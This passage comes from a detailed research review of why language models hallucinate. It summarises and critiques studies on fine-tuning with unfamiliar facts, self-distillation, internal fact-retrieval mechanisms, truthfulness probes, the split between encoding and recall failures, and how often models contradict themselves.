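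| Category | Correct answers before fine-tuning | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Every answer at temperature zero | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Some answers at temperature zero | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | None at temperature zero, but at least one random sample | 17% |
| Unknown | None | 36% |

The Unknown label seems reliable, since no fine-tuned model that Gekhman and colleagues tested answered more than 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly. They use "hallucination" to mean a wrong answer, after fine-tuning, to a question that the model could answer before. This definition is narrower than OpenAI's and amounts to factual forgetting. It excludes false answers to questions that the model could never answer.

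The researchers fine-tuned the model on 6,142 questions with correct answers and varied the share of Unknown ones. The model learned Unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Its accuracy on test questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the Unknown ones. Removing the Unknown examples gave nearly the same accuracy at that point, so they had done almost no harm. After 50 passes, the model had learned all the examples, and its test accuracy was lower when a larger share of them were Unknown.

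A linear formula fitted the results closely, explaining 86% of the variation in test accuracy:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

Here K is the share of the training set made up of known examples the model has learned, and U is the same for Unknown examples. If half of the examples are known and half are Unknown, the formula gives an accuracy of 40.6% once the model has learned all the known examples and none of the Unknown ones, and 36.4% once it has learned them all. Learning the Unknown half therefore lowers the accuracy given by the formula by about 4 points. Gekhman and colleagues measured a similar drop, from 43.0% to 38.8%, between the best stopping point and the end of training.

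Most of the drop came from facts the model had known. After 50 passes on Unknown examples only, its accuracy on HighlyKnown test questions was 55.8%, compared with 98.4% after training on HighlyKnown examples. Accuracy also fell on types of question that were absent from the fine-tuning data, by up to 6 points, compared with up to 14 for the types in the data. For example, training on Unknown answers to "Where is X located?" could lead to more errors on "Who founded Y?" Gekhman and colleagues concluded that the model had probably learned a general habit of giving answers that its knowledge does not support.

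Fine-tuning also improved recall in some cases. Training on MaybeKnown examples gave the best overall accuracy, 43.6%, compared with 40.5% for HighlyKnown examples. The gain came mainly from MaybeKnown test questions, where accuracy was 69.9% instead of 60.1%. Training and test questions shared no facts, so the model had not learned these answers from the fine-tuning data. It had become better at producing facts it already stored, which fits the idea that fine-tuning can repair some recall failures.

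Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to Unknown examples with "I don't know". In a training set that was half Unknown, this raised accuracy on attempted questions from 43.0% to 61.8% at the best stopping point, where the model attempted only 58.7% of the questions. Accuracy was still 61.8% after 50 passes. Over all questions, right answers fell from 43% to 36% and wrong answers from 57% to 22%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. The experiment tested only one model, on short answers, so other models may behave differently.

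### Learning new facts without losing old ones

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment with three open models and looked for ways to prevent the loss. They too define a hallucination as an answer the model loses in fine-tuning. They trained their main model, Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts of four types, such as the country a place belongs to. They then measured its accuracy on HighlyKnown facts held out of the training data.

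The model learned the question format in one or two passes, and its accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93%. As it learned the new facts, that accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points. When the training data contained only known facts, there was no such fall, so the new facts caused the loss. The table compares the ways of training:

| Training method | New facts learned | Held-out known facts still correct |
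|---|---|---|
| All weights, known facts only | none in the data | 95.8% |
| All weights (standard fine-tuning) | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward weights only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention weights only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All weights, with self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |

Training only the attention weights avoids most of the loss, but only because the model learns almost none of the new facts. It still learns the question format, so the method suits developers who want to change how a model responds and don't need to add knowledge. The paper's measurements in the table contradict a claim in one of its appendices that training all the attention weights is not enough to prevent forgetting.

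Self-distillation lets the model learn new facts while limiting how far its other predictions move. Kaplan and colleagues first train the model for one pass on known facts, so that it learns the question format, and save a frozen copy. They then train it on the full data with two losses:

total loss = −log p(correct token) + λ · τ² · Σ q(v) · log[q(v)/p(v)]

The first term is the ordinary training loss. In the second term, q(v) is the probability that the frozen copy gives to token v, and p(v) is the probability from the model in training, both calculated at temperature τ. The sum over the whole vocabulary is the KL divergence, which is zero when the probabilities match and grows as they differ more. The weight λ sets how much the divergence counts toward the total loss, and the training program averages both terms over the tokens in the data.

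Suppose the new fact is that Bergadena, an invented place, is in Greece. The frozen copy has never seen the name and gives Italy 48%, Spain 48% and Greece 4%. Standard fine-tuning would push Greece towards 100%. With λ and τ both set to 1, the total loss is lowest when the model gives Greece 52% and Italy and Spain 24% each. Greece becomes the top answer, so the model has learned the fact, but Italy and Spain remain plausible alternatives in the same proportion as before. (Kaplan and colleagues set τ to 0.5, which changes the figures but not the principle.)

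With self-distillation, accuracy on held-out facts ended only about 2 points below its peak. Methods that limit changes to the weights instead of the outputs were much less effective. These included LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and penalties for moving away from earlier weights. At their best settings, they left held-out accuracy between 80% and 83%. Self-distillation also worked on Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. Both ended at about 95% on held-out facts, compared with 85–86% under standard fine-tuning.

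Results were more mixed for facts that the model knew less well. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, standard fine-tuning lowered accuracy on MaybeKnown facts from about 64% to 43%, while self-distillation kept it at about 58%. Accuracy on WeaklyKnown facts fell from around 16% to 4–5% after training on HighlyKnown facts alone, but only to about 14% when the training data included Unknown facts. Removing new facts from the data therefore protects facts the model knows well but can make WeaklyKnown ones harder to recall.

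### A test on ordinary instruction data

Developers rarely fine-tune on lists of isolated facts, so Kaplan and colleagues also trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions with responses. Another language model found the examples that contained facts and turned them into questions. The researchers measured forgetting on 229 held-out questions that the model had reliably answered correctly. They measured general response quality with AlpacaEval, in which another model compares the trained model's responses to 200 instructions with reference responses.

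| | AlpacaEval score | Held-out facts correct | Change from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 38.8% | 82.0% | |
| Standard fine-tuning | 50.5% | 79.5% | −2.6 points |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% | +3.1 points |
| Attention weights only | 47.2% | 86.0% | +4.3 points |

Standard fine-tuning lowered accuracy by only 2.6 points from the start of training, or about six questions out of 229. Kaplan and colleagues emphasize the drop from 86.9%, the highest accuracy in any of the three runs, which standard fine-tuning reached after three passes. Measured from that peak, standard fine-tuning lost 7.4 points, self-distillation 1.7 and attention-only training 0.9. The AlpacaEval scores vary by one or two points between runs, so self-distillation's small lead may be chance. The results fit the earlier pattern, but they are much weaker evidence of serious forgetting in ordinary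 instruction tuning than the controlled experiment is.

### Three explanations for the loss

Kaplan and colleagues compared three explanations for why new facts damage old ones:

- **Cloned answering behaviour.** Fine-tuning rewards an answer to every question, including those the model cannot answer from its own knowledge, so the model learns to answer regardless of what it knows. Any unknown facts should then do similar harm.
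- **Limited capacity.** The network can store only so many facts, so new ones displace old ones. Harm should then grow with the number of new facts, whatever they are about.
- **Interference.** The network stores similar names in overlapping representations, so a change meant for one name also affects others. Harm should then fall mainly on facts about names that resemble the new ones.

To tell these apart, they taught the model which countries invented places are in. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The model learned all the new facts in both cases. Name-like places caused losses of several points on old facts even in small numbers, and up to 39 points when there were a million of them. Random identifiers caused losses of 0 to 4 points at every size from a thousand to a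 million. Replacing the real countries in the answers with invented ones made little difference, so the losses came from the resemblance between the place names.

A second test varied the resemblance in steps. Kaplan and colleagues replaced one or two tokens of each name-like place with pieces of random identifiers. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how similar the representations were to those of real cities, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. They then taught the model 10,000 facts of each kind:

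| Kind of place name | Similarity to real cities | Loss on held-out facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name-like, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name-like, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Training also moved the representations of real places. With name-like places, their average distance (one minus cosine similarity) from their starting points reached about 11%. With random identifiers it stayed at about 5%, and self-distillation kept it at about 5% even with name-like places.

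To explain why similarity matters, Kaplan and colleagues describe the model's store of facts as an associative memory. Each subject has a key, which is its internal representation, and each answer has a direction in the output. The memory is a table of numbers W that turns a key k into a score for each answer y:

score of y = u_y · W k

where u_y is the output direction of y. A training step on a new fact changes W, and this changes the scores for every subject whose key overlaps with the new one:

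change in score = learning rate × answer term × overlap between the two keys

The answer term depends on how closely a given answer matches the new fact's answer. This term is the same for every subject, so only the overlap determines which old facts the training step disturbs.

Take made-up scores for Milan of 6 for Italy and 3 for Greece, so that the model correctly answers Italy. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece raises the score of Greece for Bergadena by, say, 4. If the keys for Bergadena and Milan overlap by 0.8, the score of Greece for Milan rises by 3.2 to 6.2, and the model now places Milan in Greece. If the new place is instead Loc_fcfb46ee and the overlap is only 0.1, the score rises to 3.4 and Milan stays in Italy. (The example leaves out the smaller changes to Italy's score.)

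Thousands of new facts push the scores towards many different countries, and these pushes partly cancel out. What remains grows with S, the sum of the squared overlaps between an old fact's key and all the new ones. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that

chance of forgetting ≈ g(m / (learning rate × √(S/d)))

where m is the lead of the correct answer over its closest rival, d is the length of the key, and g is a function that falls as its input rises. A fact is safer if the model is more confident about it, and at greater risk if the new facts are more numerous or more similar to it. The formula also suggests why self-distillation works better than limits on the weights. Interference does its damage by shifting output scores, which self-distillation holds in place, while a limit on the weights restricts every change equally, whichever old facts it puts at risk.

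The account correctly predicts the order in the second test but is less successful at predicting differences between tests. A million random identifiers with an average similarity of 0.45 give S a value of at least 0.45² × 1,000,000, or about 200,000. For 10,000 name-like places, S cannot exceed 10,000, because no overlap is greater than 1. The formula therefore predicts more forgetting from the identifiers, but they caused a loss of at most 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the name-like places. The similarities come from the model's last layer, and the overlap that matters may be smaller elsewhere in the network. The derivation also assumes that keys stay fixed during training and that no two new facts share an answer. In the experiment, the keys moved and many places shared a country. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge these simplifications and present the account as qualitative.

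The experiments are strong evidence against limited capacity, at least for this model, which learned a million new facts with almost no loss of earlier knowledge when the names were unlike real ones. They are weaker evidence against cloned behaviour. A model might learn to guess a country for any unfamiliar name that looks like a place, and treat random identifiers as a separate kind of question. That habit would also spread more between names that look more alike. Kaplan and colleagues counted only answers that the model had known before, so they did not test the main concern of the cloning explanation, that fine-tuning makes the model guess more often on questions it could never answer. Gekhman and colleagues also found harm on unrelated types of question, which fits a general habit better than interference between similar names, though either could explain why that effect was smaller.

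The loss of known facts and the benefit of self-distillation have the broadest support, because they appeared in three models from two families and across four types of fact. The evidence for interference is narrower, because the invented-place tests used only one type of fact, the country a place is in, and apparently only the model with 1.5 billion parameters. These tests do not show whether names of people or books interfere in the same way, or whether much larger models, which have longer keys and may retain facts better, lose as much. They also do not show whether the lost facts are erased. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that interference may sometimes prevent the network from retrieving a fact it still stores.

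## Whether the model holds the fact it gets wrong

Encoding failures and recall failures look the same in a model's output. To tell them apart, researchers read and alter the numbers inside the network, or check whether a different prompt produces the right answer.

### How a transformer retrieves a fact

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied how two older open models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, complete statements such as "Beats Music is owned by". The right answer is "Apple". Here Beats Music is the subject, ownership is the relation and Apple is the attribute. The models typically retrieved an attribute in three steps:

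1. In the early layers, the representation at the last token of "Beats Music" gathers many associations with the company, mostly from the feed-forward layers.
2. Attention brings information about the relation, "is owned by", to the last token of the prompt.
3. In later layers, attention from the last token to "Beats Music" extracts the attribute that fits the relation, and the model outputs "Apple".

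Geva and colleagues tested the first step by converting the subject's representation into token scores, as the network normally does only after its final layer. In the upper layers, nearly half of the 50 top-scoring tokens also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. For "Iron Man", these tokens included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". Cancelling the output of ten successive early feed-forward layers in GPT-2 cut this share by about 88%, while cancelling attention cut it by less than 30%.

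To study the other two steps, they stopped the last token from attending to particular words in a few neighbouring layers. Blocking attention to the subject lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35–45%, and this drop occurred in earlier layers, which suggests that information about the relation reaches the last token before the attribute does. In 68% of GPT-2's queries, the final answer was the top token in the update from at least one attention layer. That answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's representation, so attention does more than copy the strongest association.

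Not all the associations that a model gathers about a subject are facts about it. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, GPT-2's top tokens included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". An error could therefore arise because the subject's representation lacks the right attribute or because attention extracts a wrong one. Geva and colleagues analysed only correct answers, so their results do not show how often either happens.

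Where models store facts also varies. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirmed the role of early feed-forward layers in GPT-type models but found that Qwen-based models rely more on attention layers. Even in GPT-2, Geva and colleagues found links between subjects and attributes in the weights of some attention layers.

### Signals that a name is familiar

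The network always outputs some token, whether or not it has a relevant fact to retrieve. To abstain, it needs some signal that the fact is missing. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for one in Google's Gemma 2 models using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that rewrites a representation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

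representation ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + constant

Each d is a fixed direction, and each a is the strength of that direction. At any moment, most of the strengths are zero. Researchers infer what a direction represents from the texts in which it is active.

Ferrando and colleagues asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They labelled a name known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if the model got every fact wrong. One direction was active almost only on known names of all four types, and another almost only on unknown names. The "known" direction was active on Michael Jordan and the film *12 Angry Men*, and the "unknown" direction on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

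They then changed the representations while the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model answered 100 questions about unknown names. To do this, they added a multiple of one direction:

new representation = old representation + α × d

Adding the "unknown" direction made the model decline almost every question, and could make it decline even a question about a famous player. Adding the "known" direction made it decline slightly less often, and in one case it invented an answer about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. The added vectors were about twice as long as the representation, so these tests show that the directions can control the answer, but not that they do so at their normal strength. There is more convincing evidence for that from a test in which the researchers altered the weights so that the network could no longer produce the "unknown" direction, and the model declined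 far less often. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion.

The same directions also affected retrieval. Adding the "unknown" direction made the later layers attend less to a name, even a known one, which interferes with the third of Geva and colleagues' steps. The directions came from an autoencoder trained on the pretrained model, yet they influenced the fine-tuned chat model. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning used an existing signal instead of creating one.

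Anthropic researchers described a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku in a 2025 study in the company's online series, the Transformer Circuits Thread. They drew attribution graphs, which estimate how strongly each internal feature activates or suppresses others for a particular prompt. In Haiku, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default when a user addresses the assistant. A familiar name activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features and let the model respond.

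When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, Haiku answered basketball. It declined to answer the same question about the unfamiliar name Michael Batkin. Outside a conversation, however, it completed the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". When the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features in the Batkin conversation, Haiku named a seemingly random sport. When they weakened these features in the Jordan conversation, it sometimes gave answers such as "Hypothetical".

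This mechanism can fail when a model recognizes a name but lacks the requested fact. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made Haiku decline. For Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, those features were inactive and Haiku declined without intervention. The Karpathy error need not involve a stored fact about his papers. The signal for a familiar name was strong enough to let Haiku answer, and it then produced a plausible title.

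The circuit is only a partial explanation. Activating the "unknown name" features did not make Haiku decline the question about Jordan, and the interventions that did work had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. The researchers also examined only a few prompts in detail.

### Reading truthfulness from internal states

A familiar name does not show whether a particular answer is right, so researchers use probes to predict this from a model's representations. A probe is a simple classifier, like those Allen-Zhu and Li trained. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes on four versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They use "hallucination" for any error, including mistakes in arithmetic and common-sense reasoning.

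Their main discovery was that the signal is strongest at the tokens of the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in the response "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". Earlier probes usually read the last token of the whole response. The table compares methods on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The score is the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.50 is no better than guessing.

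| Method | Mistral 7B Instruct | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score among the answer's tokens | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Probe at the end of the response | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Probe at the answer's last token | 0.85 | 0.83 |

A high probe score does not prove that the model stored the right answer. The probe at the end of the question scores 0.76 for Mistral before the model has produced an answer, so the probe may detect how difficult the question is or how familiar its subject is. A model could also detect that an answer is wrong without having stored the right one. For example, it could represent "Sydney is probably not the capital" without representing which city is.

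Probes also transferred poorly between kinds of task. A probe trained on one set of factual questions worked on other sets, but on tasks that need different skills it was rarely better than a method based only on the model's output scores. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several task-specific signals of correctness instead of a universal one. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but showing that the network uses it to choose an answer requires an intervention, such as adding or removing a direction in its activations.

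Orgad and colleagues came closer to testing for stored answers by having each model answer the same question 30 times and using the probe to choose among the responses. This raised accuracy on all the tasks they examined, by as much as 30 to 40 points in some groups of questions where the model usually gave a wrong answer or gave right and wrong answers about equally often. The gains in these groups are larger than the overall gain, partly because choosing the most common response often fails by construction when most responses are wrong, which leaves the probe plenty of room to improve on it. Still, the overall gain suggests that the representations contained information about the right answer that ordinary generation did not use.

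### Answers that a model can rank but not produce

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, designed a stricter test, which compares different answers to the same question. A probe can't succeed by recognizing easy questions, because every answer it compares belongs to the same one. They measure knowledge of a fact as

K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher ÷ all pairs of a right and a wrong answer

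The score may come from the model's output probabilities or from a probe of its representations. Gekhman and colleagues call knowledge hidden if the probe's score gives a higher K than any score based on outputs.

For example, the researchers asked Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58, which is a bus, though BMW also has an engine called the B58. They paired each of two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", with each of four wrong ones, making eight pairs. The model was more likely to generate the right answer in only three pairs, because it gave "BMW" a high probability. When the researchers asked the model whether each answer was true and ranked the answers by the probability of "True", five pairs were ranked correctly. The probe ranked all eight correctly.

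They tested Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers and added the right one if it was missing. On average, K was 40% higher with the probe than with the best method based on outputs. The difference was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama.

In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one although the model had not produced it in any of the 1,000 attempts. A stricter count, which also requires that the model give the right answer a probability below 1%, puts the figure at 7.2%. The practical consequences appear when the probe selects the final answer:

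| Method of choosing an answer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Most likely token at each step | 21.2% |
| Most common answer in 1,000 samples | 22.0% |
| Highest probe score among the samples | 23.7% |
| Highest probe score, with the right answer added if missing | 32.0% |

The method in the last row requires already knowing the right answer, so it can't be used in practice. Its result shows that the main obstacle was often getting the model to produce that answer, rather than picking it out afterwards.

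This is better evidence of stored facts than ordinary error detection, but the comparison favours the probe because only the probe was trained on labelled answers. The definition also requires the probe to beat every possible method based on outputs, and Gekhman and colleagues tested three. A better way of asking the model to judge answers might reveal some of the knowledge they call hidden. The strength of the 9% result also depends on how many different wrong answers the right one was ranked against, since a random ranking would put the right answer above nine wrong ones 10% of the time.

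### Confident errors on facts a model can recall

A model can also fail to give an answer that it gives reliably under slightly different conditions. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model answered correctly every time, both at temperature zero and in random samples. They then put the same questions after one of two short introductions, in which either a child asks for help with a school project or two students, Alice and Bob, are taking a general knowledge test.

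The model was often confident in the answers that became wrong. Simhi and colleagues measured confidence in three ways, including the probability of the answer's first token, and chose the threshold that best separated right from wrong answers. Between 10% and 40% of the errors were above that threshold. With the child's introduction, about a fifth of the pretrained Mistral 7B's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5. For the instruction-tuned version, about a fifth had a probability of at least 0.9.

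These percentages cover only errors on questions that the models had answered reliably before. Random variation alone does not explain the confident errors. For Mistral on TriviaQA, 28% of the confident errors made with either introduction were made with both, compared with 5% for random groups of errors of the same size.

The errors with the student introduction may be accurate imitations of a weak student rather than recall failures, because that text describes Alice as the smarter student, contains spelling mistakes and asks Bob to answer. The child's introduction gives no such reason to answer badly, so its results are better evidence of recall failure. Either way, a check that flags only low-confidence answers would miss these errors. *HACK* (2025) therefore proposes classifying hallucinations both by whether the model has the relevant knowledge and by how certain it is.

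### Separating encoding from recall in 13 models

Probes require access to a model's internal numbers, which companies such as OpenAI and Google do not provide for their main models. Calderon and colleagues instead used only prompts and responses, which let them test 13 models, from Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. They built a test called WikiProfile from 2,150 facts in Wikipedia.

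The test for encoding gave a model the article's text up to the point where the fact appears, typically about 100 words. This text resembles what the model saw in pretraining, so it should make recall as easy as possible. The model had to continue the text in one task and answer a question about the fact in the other. A fact counted as encoded if more than half of the gradable responses to either task were right.

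To test knowledge, they asked four questions without the article. Two asked for the fact in its original direction, such as where Oasis played their first gig, and two asked in reverse, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. They counted a fact as known only if most gradable responses to each of the four questions were right. They asked these questions with and without thinking, in which a model generates intermediate reasoning before its final answer. The results place each fact in one of five groups:

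| Group | Passes an encoding task | Passes all four questions |
|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Without thinking |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking |
| Recall failure | Yes | No |
| Encoding failure | No | No |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking |

The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26–34% directly (the paper's introduction gives 25–33%), and 11–12% even with thinking. Recall failures made up more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors and a larger share of stronger models' errors. In the Gemma 3 family, increasing the size from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters reduced encoding failures from 85% to 23% of facts, but recall failures made up a growing share of the remaining errors.

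Calderon and colleagues found that recall was harder for rare facts and reversed questions. They measured rarity by how often people viewed the Wikipedia page. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least viewed fifth, a difference of 5 points. The difference was wider for recall, and thinking reduced it, as the table shows. The table counts only encoded facts, and its figures with thinking are calculated from the gains the paper reports.

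| | Recalled without thinking | Recalled with thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, popular facts | 84.6% | 95.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, rare facts | 63.3% | 83.4% |
| GPT-5, original direction | 82.9% | about 95% |
| GPT-5, reversed | 74% | about 93% |

These results are consistent with the proof that models must guess about facts missing from their training text. Wikipedia is a standard source of training data and covers relatively prominent subjects, so its facts are among those a model is most likely to have stored. The share of encoding failures could be much higher for facts about private individuals or a company's internal records.

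### Why thinking helps recall

Each WikiProfile question asks for a single fact, so answering it should not require several steps of reasoning. Even so, thinking let models designed for it recover 40–65% of the encoded facts they could not recall directly, but only 5–20% of the facts they had not encoded.

Calderon and colleagues considered three explanations for why thinking helps. Thinking might produce more varied answers, which makes a lucky right answer more likely. But the models gave right answers more consistently with thinking, which rules this out as the main cause. Thinking might also help a model infer a fact from other facts, or retrieve the fact directly. They favour retrieval because the questions are simple and the gains depend so strongly on encoding. They acknowledge that inference could produce some of the same pattern, since a model that lacks a fact may also lack the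 related facts needed to infer it.

The definitions could also contribute to the difference. An encoded fact can fail the knowledge test because of one wrong answer out of four, in which case thinking has to correct only that answer. The model probably gets more of the questions wrong when it never encoded the fact. Thinking clearly improves answers to simple factual questions, but the comparison does not establish that better retrieval is the reason.

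### From producing a fact to knowing it

The distinction between encoding and knowing depends partly on how many tests a fact must pass. One success in two tasks is enough for encoding, while knowledge requires four successes out of four. Suppose a model passes 90% of all tasks and questions, with errors that fall independently and no difference between the article's context and a bare question. The results would be

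encoded = 1 − 0.1² = 99%

known = 0.9⁴ ≈ 66%

This would look like nearly complete encoding with a recall failure for a third of the facts, even though the context made no difference.

The same effect can exaggerate the difference between rare and popular facts. If the model passed 96% of the tests on popular facts and 89% on rare ones, encoding would be 99.8% and 98.8%, while knowledge would be about 85% and 63%. These figures are close to Gemini 3 Pro's actual recall rates. In practice, errors about the same fact are probably related, which would make the effect smaller. Even so, the 26–34% does not measure the share of facts that a model fails to produce when a user asks one question. A fairer comparison would use the same number of tasks and the same pass mark with and without the article.

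A model may also pass some of the encoding tasks by guessing. A passage about a person's career contains clues to their employer or home city, and a model could infer the fact from these without having stored it. Calderon and colleagues discarded facts that seemed easy to guess, but they used another language model to identify them. Running the same tasks on articles about events after a model's training would show how often it can succeed from context alone.

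Calderon and colleagues compared questions close to the article's wording with more natural versions and found no significant difference in performance in 104 statistical tests. This shows that neither style was harder on average, but models could still have answered the two versions of a question inconsistently, with gains on some facts cancelling losses on others.

The interpretation of reversed questions is even less certain. When Calderon and colleagues offered four possible answers, reversed questions were no harder than those in the original direction, and for nine models they were easier. They take this as evidence that the models had learned the link in both directions but could not always recall it. But if "Oasis" is among the options, a model can start from the band and recall the Boardwalk club, the direction it originally learned. It can then choose correctly without having stored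 any link from the club to the band.

Failing to name Oasis without the options would still be a recall failure by Calderon and colleagues' definition, because the model can produce the fact in another context. But fine-tuning may not easily repair it, since the model might need to learn a new link from the club to the band, not just get better at using an existing one. Fine-tuning on questions likewise failed to repair most of the recall failures in Allen-Zhu and Li's single-biography models.

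## How often models contradict themselves

If a model can produce a stored fact only under some conditions, its answers should change when someone rewords the question. Researchers have tested this and several other kinds of contradiction, with scores ranging from almost zero to about 90%. The tests count different things, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

### Reworded questions

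ParaRel, the gap-filling test that Elazar and colleagues published in 2021, has 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations, such as the one between a person and their birthplace. The team filled the patterns with the subjects of about 27,000 facts and measured consistency only on the 31 relations that allow a single right answer. *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023), which revised the test as ParaRel*, kept that restriction. The models could choose only from a list of possible answers, such as cities for a birthplace, which makes agreement easier.

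BERT-large, an early Google model that fills gaps in text, was the most consistent, giving matching answers for 61.1% of pairs of wordings. It got 29.5% of the facts right in every wording and 65.7% right in at least one, so it got about 36% right in some wordings but not others. Guessing probably explains part of the inconsistency, since the model's answers matched less often on facts it never got right (48.1%) than on facts it got right at least once (65.2%).

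Later tests mostly use chat models that answer freely, so comparing them with BERT would mix the effects of size, fine-tuning and test design. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 models, the strongest of them GPT-4.1, on questions of fact and mathematics. A language model wrote several paraphrases of each question, and automatic checks removed those that were too close to the original or changed its meaning. Average accuracy usually moved by no more than 5 points. Single questions were much less stable:

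- For up to 23% of questions, the most common grade across the paraphrases differed from the grade for the original wording.
- Up to 47% of the sets of paraphrases contained more than one grade.

Average accuracy can hide how often a model contradicts itself. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, GPT-3.5's accuracy was 52.3% with the original wording and 52.7% by majority across paraphrases, yet the grade changed for 16.5% of the questions.

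Some of these changes are not contradictions. Faghih and colleagues graded answers to the factual questions as correct, incorrect or not attempted, so a right answer and an abstention count as conflicting, while two different wrong answers count as agreeing. On SimpleQA, the grade changed for 21.8% of GPT-3.5's answers. At least a quarter of those changes must have been between a wrong answer and an abstention, because the model was right on only 9.1% of the questions in their original wording and 6.8% by majority.

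### Models that reject their own answers

In June 2023, Li and colleagues measured how often a model's judgment of an answer matched its own attempt to produce one. In three of their six tasks, including arithmetic, the model had to give a right or deliberately wrong answer and then judge it. In the other three, it had to pick its own answer from two options shown in random order. Random judgments would match 50% of the time.

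| Model | Arithmetic | Trivia | Writing as a given persona | Average of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 67.7% | 89.6% | 79.6% | 79.1% |
| GPT-4 | 75.6% | 95.3% | 52.0% | 75.8% |
| Alpaca-30B | 53.9% | 79.9% | 49.0% | 59.9% |

(The averages for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 leave out a task on harmful questions.)

A mismatch can occur even when the model's judgment is right. In one example from the persona task, the model had to write about the benefits of the Second Amendment as an advocate of gun control. It wrote that the right to bear arms is critical, and then judged that a supporter of the amendment was the more likely author. That judgment was sensible, but the model had failed to follow the persona. GPT-4's score of 52% may therefore reflect failures to follow instructions more than conflicting beliefs.

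Among later models too, those that answer better are not always better at judging answers. *UQ* (2025), a test built on unsolved questions, found that OpenAI's o3 answered less accurately than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro but was better at validating answers. *RankAlign* (2025) proposes a finer measure than counting matches, which is the correlation between the scores a model assigns to many candidate answers when producing an answer and the scores it assigns when judging one.

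Ahn and Yin compared two judgments instead, asking once for the correct options in a multiple-choice question and once for the incorrect ones. The options missing from the second reply form a second list of supposedly correct answers, and the two lists should match:

inconsistency score = 1 − 2 × options on both lists ÷ total length of the two lists

In the arithmetic example where GPT-4 called option C both correct and incorrect, its second reply listed C, D and E as incorrect, which leaves A and B as correct. Neither was in its first list of correct options, so the score is 100%. If GPT-4 had listed only D and E as incorrect, that would have left A, B and C, and the score would have been 50% even though no option received both labels. GPT-4's average score of 40% therefore does not mean that it contradicted itself on 40% of the questions. The five open models averaged between 60% and 80%.

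Running the prompts again changed these scores by less than a point, so chance does not explain them. Trouble with the word "incorrect" may explain some of them. GPT-4's score fell when Ahn and Yin added a reminder that the incorrect options are those that differ from the correct ones. Models with higher scores also tended to make more errors on a separate test of negation (correlation 0.67), but with only six models, this could be chance.

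### Potemkin understanding

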